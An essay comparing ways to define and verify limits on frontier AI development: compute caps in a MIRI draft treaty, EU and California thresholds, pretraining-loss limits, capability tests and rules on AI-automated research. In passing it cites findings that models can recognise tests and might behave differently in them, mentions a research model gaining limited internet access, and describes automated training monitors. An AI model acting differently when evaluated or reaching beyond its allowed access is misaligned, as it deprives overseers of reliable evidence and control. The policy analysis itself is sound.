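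The term "super intelligence" has since become vaguer. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a set of voluntary safety commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out that the accord uses the term to mean AI in general, as President Trump prefers. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) describes this as an official renaming. In that sense, a ban on developing super intelligence would cover a spam filter. Palm oil companies had a similar problem when they used "HCS forest" in two senses.

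The most detailed proposal for a prohibition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty in which each country promises not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence". It defines superintelligence as AI whose thinking is so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

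Nobody could safely run that test, so the draft has the other parties assume that any developer who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence. The definition explains why the limits exist, but whether someone has broken the treaty depends on the limits, and the main ones restrict how many arithmetic operations computers perform.

### Counting the arithmetic

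A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one simple calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have decimal places. Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of them, and regulators use the total to measure the model's scale. The idea of a worldwide cap dates back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* contained a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development.

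| Rule | Line in FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, training without approval | 10²² | The developer needs approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft, further training of an existing model | 10²³ | Forbidden |
| MIRI draft, any training run | 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk", which brings extra duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer has to meet transparency duties |

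Each step up in the exponent is a tenfold increase, so the California line is a hundred times MIRI's cap. According to *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety practices and report severe incidents. Unlike MIRI's cap, the law allows a company to use ten times the Californian figure, as long as it meets those requirements.

A developer can estimate the total for a standard language model in advance:

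training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, or about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

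DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is a useful example because it falls between two of the lines. Its developer reported that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This agrees with Scher and colleagues' figure of 3 × 10²⁴, which is about three times MIRI's cap and a third of the European threshold. To stay under MIRI's cap with the same model, DeepSeek would have had to stop training after about 4.5 trillion tokens. A manager could work that out before renting any chips, whereas GAR's managers could not tell which forest they had to leave standing until someone had surveyed the land.

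Outsiders can't do the sum so easily, because many companies don't publish the numbers. Published numbers can also be misused. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small part of them at a time. A critic who put the total into the formula would get about 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and well over the European line. Since 2024, companies have had clusters the size of 100,000 H100s, a common AI chip that can do 989 trillion operations a second. Running for 90 days at 40 per cent of full speed, such a cluster would do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. This casts doubt on the claim in Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* that no current model reaches 10²⁶ and that the line is several orders of magnitude above the current generation.

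A compute limit also depends on which training is counted together. SB 53 adds any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The MIRI draft applies its limits to each run separately. On a literal reading, a developer could put an existing model through a hundred runs of just under 10²² FLOP each without needing approval for any of them. The drafters would surely consider this evasion, but the Californian wording guards against it better.

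The draft does limit the hardware that anyone may use without monitoring to the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of these chips would take about a week to do 10²² FLOP. At that rate, a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take nearly two years, which would probably deter people, but a forbidden run of 10²³ FLOP on an existing model would take only about ten weeks.

### The same number buys more each year

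Thirty-five tonnes of carbon on a hectare represents the same amount of vegetation now as in 2011, but the model a developer can train with 10²⁴ operations improves every year as researchers find more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within MIRI's cap after about a year. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations, which nobody would monitor, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today.

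Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

For this reason the draft restricts research as well as training. Its drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a cap on computing alone would let AI improve through better methods. The restriction would have to cover data as well as algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the split may be different at the frontier. Still, a ban on new algorithms could miss most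 of the improvement if it ignored how companies choose and clean their data. The MIRI draft does cover data curation and data generation.

Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between computation and ability. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then have it practise tasks and reward it for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A rule like SB 53 counts the operations used in reinforcement learning, but each of them may add more ability than an operation used in pretraining.

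None of these limits covers what a model does after training. A company can let a finished model reason for longer, or run thousands of copies at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up at about the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing per answer, but it can't cleanly separate their effects. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A cap on training would apply to the model those agents ran on, but not to the computing they used during those 88 hours.

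The newest evidence is about pretraining itself. In November 2026 OpenAI published the "loss" of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

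A cap on computing would have prevented this if OpenAI simply used far more computing, but if OpenAI found better methods, much of the gain could have come from runs under the cap. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a user of the forum LessWrong, suggests that both contributed, because OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research all at once and made several bigger runs. This is plausible, and it would make the jump look less like a permanent change in the pace of progress. But we can't determine the cause from loss figures unless OpenAI also says how many operations each model took to train.

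### Compute as a first filter

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training it. The operation count is available earlier and is fairly easy to define, though they do not defend it as a good measure of danger. They also note that treaties often use numerical caps because numbers leave less to argue about. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, although a 149-kiloton bomb is also dangerous.

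A compute count is also better suited to choosing which training runs to inspect than to deciding which to forbid. Large runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so a high threshold covers only a few companies, which regulators can then examine closely. The MIRI draft works partly this way. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer has to hand over its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors both have to approve the run. The technical body may also allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The role of carbon in the forest method changed in a similar way, from the test itself to a guide to where assessors should look.

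This is a good defence of the European and Californian lines, which determine who has to report. If a harmless model crosses one, its developer only has to do some paperwork. It is a weaker defence of an outright ban, which would stop harmless runs above the line and permit dangerous ones below it. A filter can also miss dangerous models, and as methods improve, such models will need less computing, so somebody has to keep lowering the line.

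The rules give that job to very different people. In California, the Department of Technology will advise lawmakers from 2027 on redefining the scope of SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis, and the lawmakers would then have to act. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by letting a state body set the computing threshold from 2027, in the version the California State Assembly analysed, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The European Commission can change the EU's figure without a whole new law. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's council approved it, and either the United States or China could block it.

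If efficiency triples each year, the real limit rises ninefold in the two years a legislature takes to amend its figure. But if an official can change the figure overnight, a company will find it harder to plan a training run that takes months.

### Limiting how well a model predicts text

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". A limit on pace needs some measure of progress. Two months later OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies compare their models by pretraining loss, also called perplexity.

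His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* how a limit might work. Each company would promise not to train a model below a certain loss until it reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Unlike the European and Californian rules, this would forbid an act, but only for companies that agreed to it.

Loss has an advantage over a count of operations because a company that finds a more efficient method lowers its loss and so reaches the limit sooner. A manager can also roughly forecast a run's final loss. But loss does not capture reinforcement learning at all. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years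 later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 might have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in those three years.

According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that companies limited in their pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and would use the delay to find better training methods. A limit on one stage of training could therefore make the next jump in capability larger.

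The measures don't move together either. The loss of OpenAI's models broke from its earlier trend in 2026, but two indices of overall ability stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

Checking a loss limit from outside would be hard. Companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase. The test text has to stay secret, because a company could otherwise train on it and improve its score without improving its model. But outsiders can't repeat a measurement made on secret text. An independent body could perhaps hold the text and run the test itself, if companies let it use their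 unreleased models.

### Testing what a model can do

A line drawn at a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, would follow the danger most closely. OpenAI already draws such lines in its *Preparedness Framework*. The company promises not to release a model that reaches a "High" level of ability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

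These levels trigger precautions but do not forbid the ability itself. OpenAI also decides which precautions are sufficient. An internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company can also rewrite the document, and it was doing so in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

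A ban on reaching an ability would be difficult to obey, because a developer finds out what a model can do by training it. It is as if a palm oil company had to clear a hectare to learn whether it had been forest. The best remedy is probably to test the model at intervals during training and stop when it comes close to the banned ability. The MIRI draft lets inspectors ask for copies of a partly trained model and order a pause if they see worrying abilities. This approach works if abilities grow gradually and nobody finds a way to get much more out of the model after training.

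The tests have their own problems. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of 19 tests of how models behave and 36 of what they can do. Girit, Hariharan and Shor found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a scene looks fake. A model that can identify a test's purpose could, in principle, behave differently in it. Tests can also overstate what a model can do. In another METR study, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a well-known coding test. So a company and its critics could test the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it had crossed the line, just as two assessors might disagree about a stand of saplings.

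### When AI does the research

Many people inside the companies worry more about AI that helps build its successors faster than about any single model. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki and Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the American government to support the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and says those tools do not yet exist.

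The statement does not define "automated". AI already writes much of the code at these companies, so a ban on any help from AI would stop most of their work, including safety research. Kaplan draws the line at "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". A manager could follow a rule that a person must approve every change to a training run. The company's logs would record whether someone had clicked "approve", but not whether they had understood the change. A researcher with hundreds of approvals a day might approve some changes without understanding them.

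A rule could instead forbid AI from speeding up research by more than a certain factor, but this is very hard to measure. METR (2026) notes that only a few good benchmarks cover AI research, and that most of them give no human score for comparison or give one only for 8 or 40 hours of work. A direct experiment comparing researchers with and without AI is difficult to do accurately. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argued that this implies more than a twofold gain for the individual researcher. Whether this exceeded a threefold limit would depend on which figure the regulator used.

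Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold of this kind, which applies if AI has greatly accelerated progress or if the company expects it to. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

A rule based on expectations gives the advance warning a ban would need, but outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic wrote the threshold, made the forecast and announced the result, and a company that wanted to avoid crossing its own threshold could forecast slower progress.

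The outside evidence is mixed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

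The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation on the comment page *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning and AI was not yet good enough to help much with research. Anthropic's single doubling came in late 2025 and may be the same improvement arriving later. METR's estimate deserves more weight in one respect, because METR saw data that nostalgebraist did not. But if nostalgebraist is right, an ordinary improvement in training would have counted as a breach under a rule against automated research.

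### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI has twice chosen which AI work to stop, and it chose differently each time. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. One reason was early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. After that pause, the largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller runs and tests went ahead. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that many other jobs had to wait until the company had moved them to more secure systems.

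The August line was therefore defined by both a stage of training and the model's purpose, and it covered the stage that a loss limit would not cover. The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

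Neither pause set its limit as a number of operations. That is sensible for a pause inside one company, because staff know which runs are the big ones and an executive can settle doubtful cases quickly. A treaty would need a more exact definition. "Most capable" depends on whose models are compared, and "intended for release" depends on a plan that the company can change, so a developer under pressure could relabel a run as research.

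OpenAI also introduced a rule for stopping individual runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they have to pause the run. This is the clearest instruction to a manager in any of these cases. It forbids continuing a run after an unexplained alarm, however large the model is. But the rule depends on the monitors detecting the activity, and people outside OpenAI can't see the alarms.

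### What a satellite cannot see

GAR's critics could buy a satellite image and see whether trees were still standing. Large data centres are also visible from orbit, and their heat and electricity consumption give some idea of how heavily their chips are being used. But a data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Outsiders learned of both OpenAI pauses because OpenAI announced them.

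To make up for this, the MIRI draft requires countries to find their existing AI chips, move all but the smallest groups of them into declared buildings and let inspectors in. It also requires interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues hope that chips will eventually be able to report their own activity, but think that inspectors need physical access for now. Forest campaigners could look at the trees without first locating the forest's owner. Outside checks on AI companies today are much weaker than those in the draft. Evaluators such as METR see only what a company agrees to show them, so they have even less to go on than reviewers of reports by assessors whom plantation companies paid.

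Evidence of a breach also lasts longer in a forest. Someone who suspects that a company cleared land in 2019 can look up images from 2018. No public archive shows what a data centre was computing last year, and a company can delete its own records. A finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and nobody can take it back once the developer has released it openly. For models that already exist, the MIRI draft forbids only large amounts of further training.

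The two cases differ most in how much error is tolerable. If a mapper wrongly classes 50 hectares of young forest as scrub, the company destroys those 50 hectares, but the rest of the forest remains. The forest method could therefore work with uncertain boundaries, and even let companies exchange a small patch for a larger one elsewhere. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence, built by anyone anywhere, could kill everyone. If they are right, restraint by other developers could not make up for one forbidden training run, and the limit has to be well below the point where anyone expects danger. They set their cap slightly below the scale of the leading models of 2025 for this reason, though they still call their numbers guesses.
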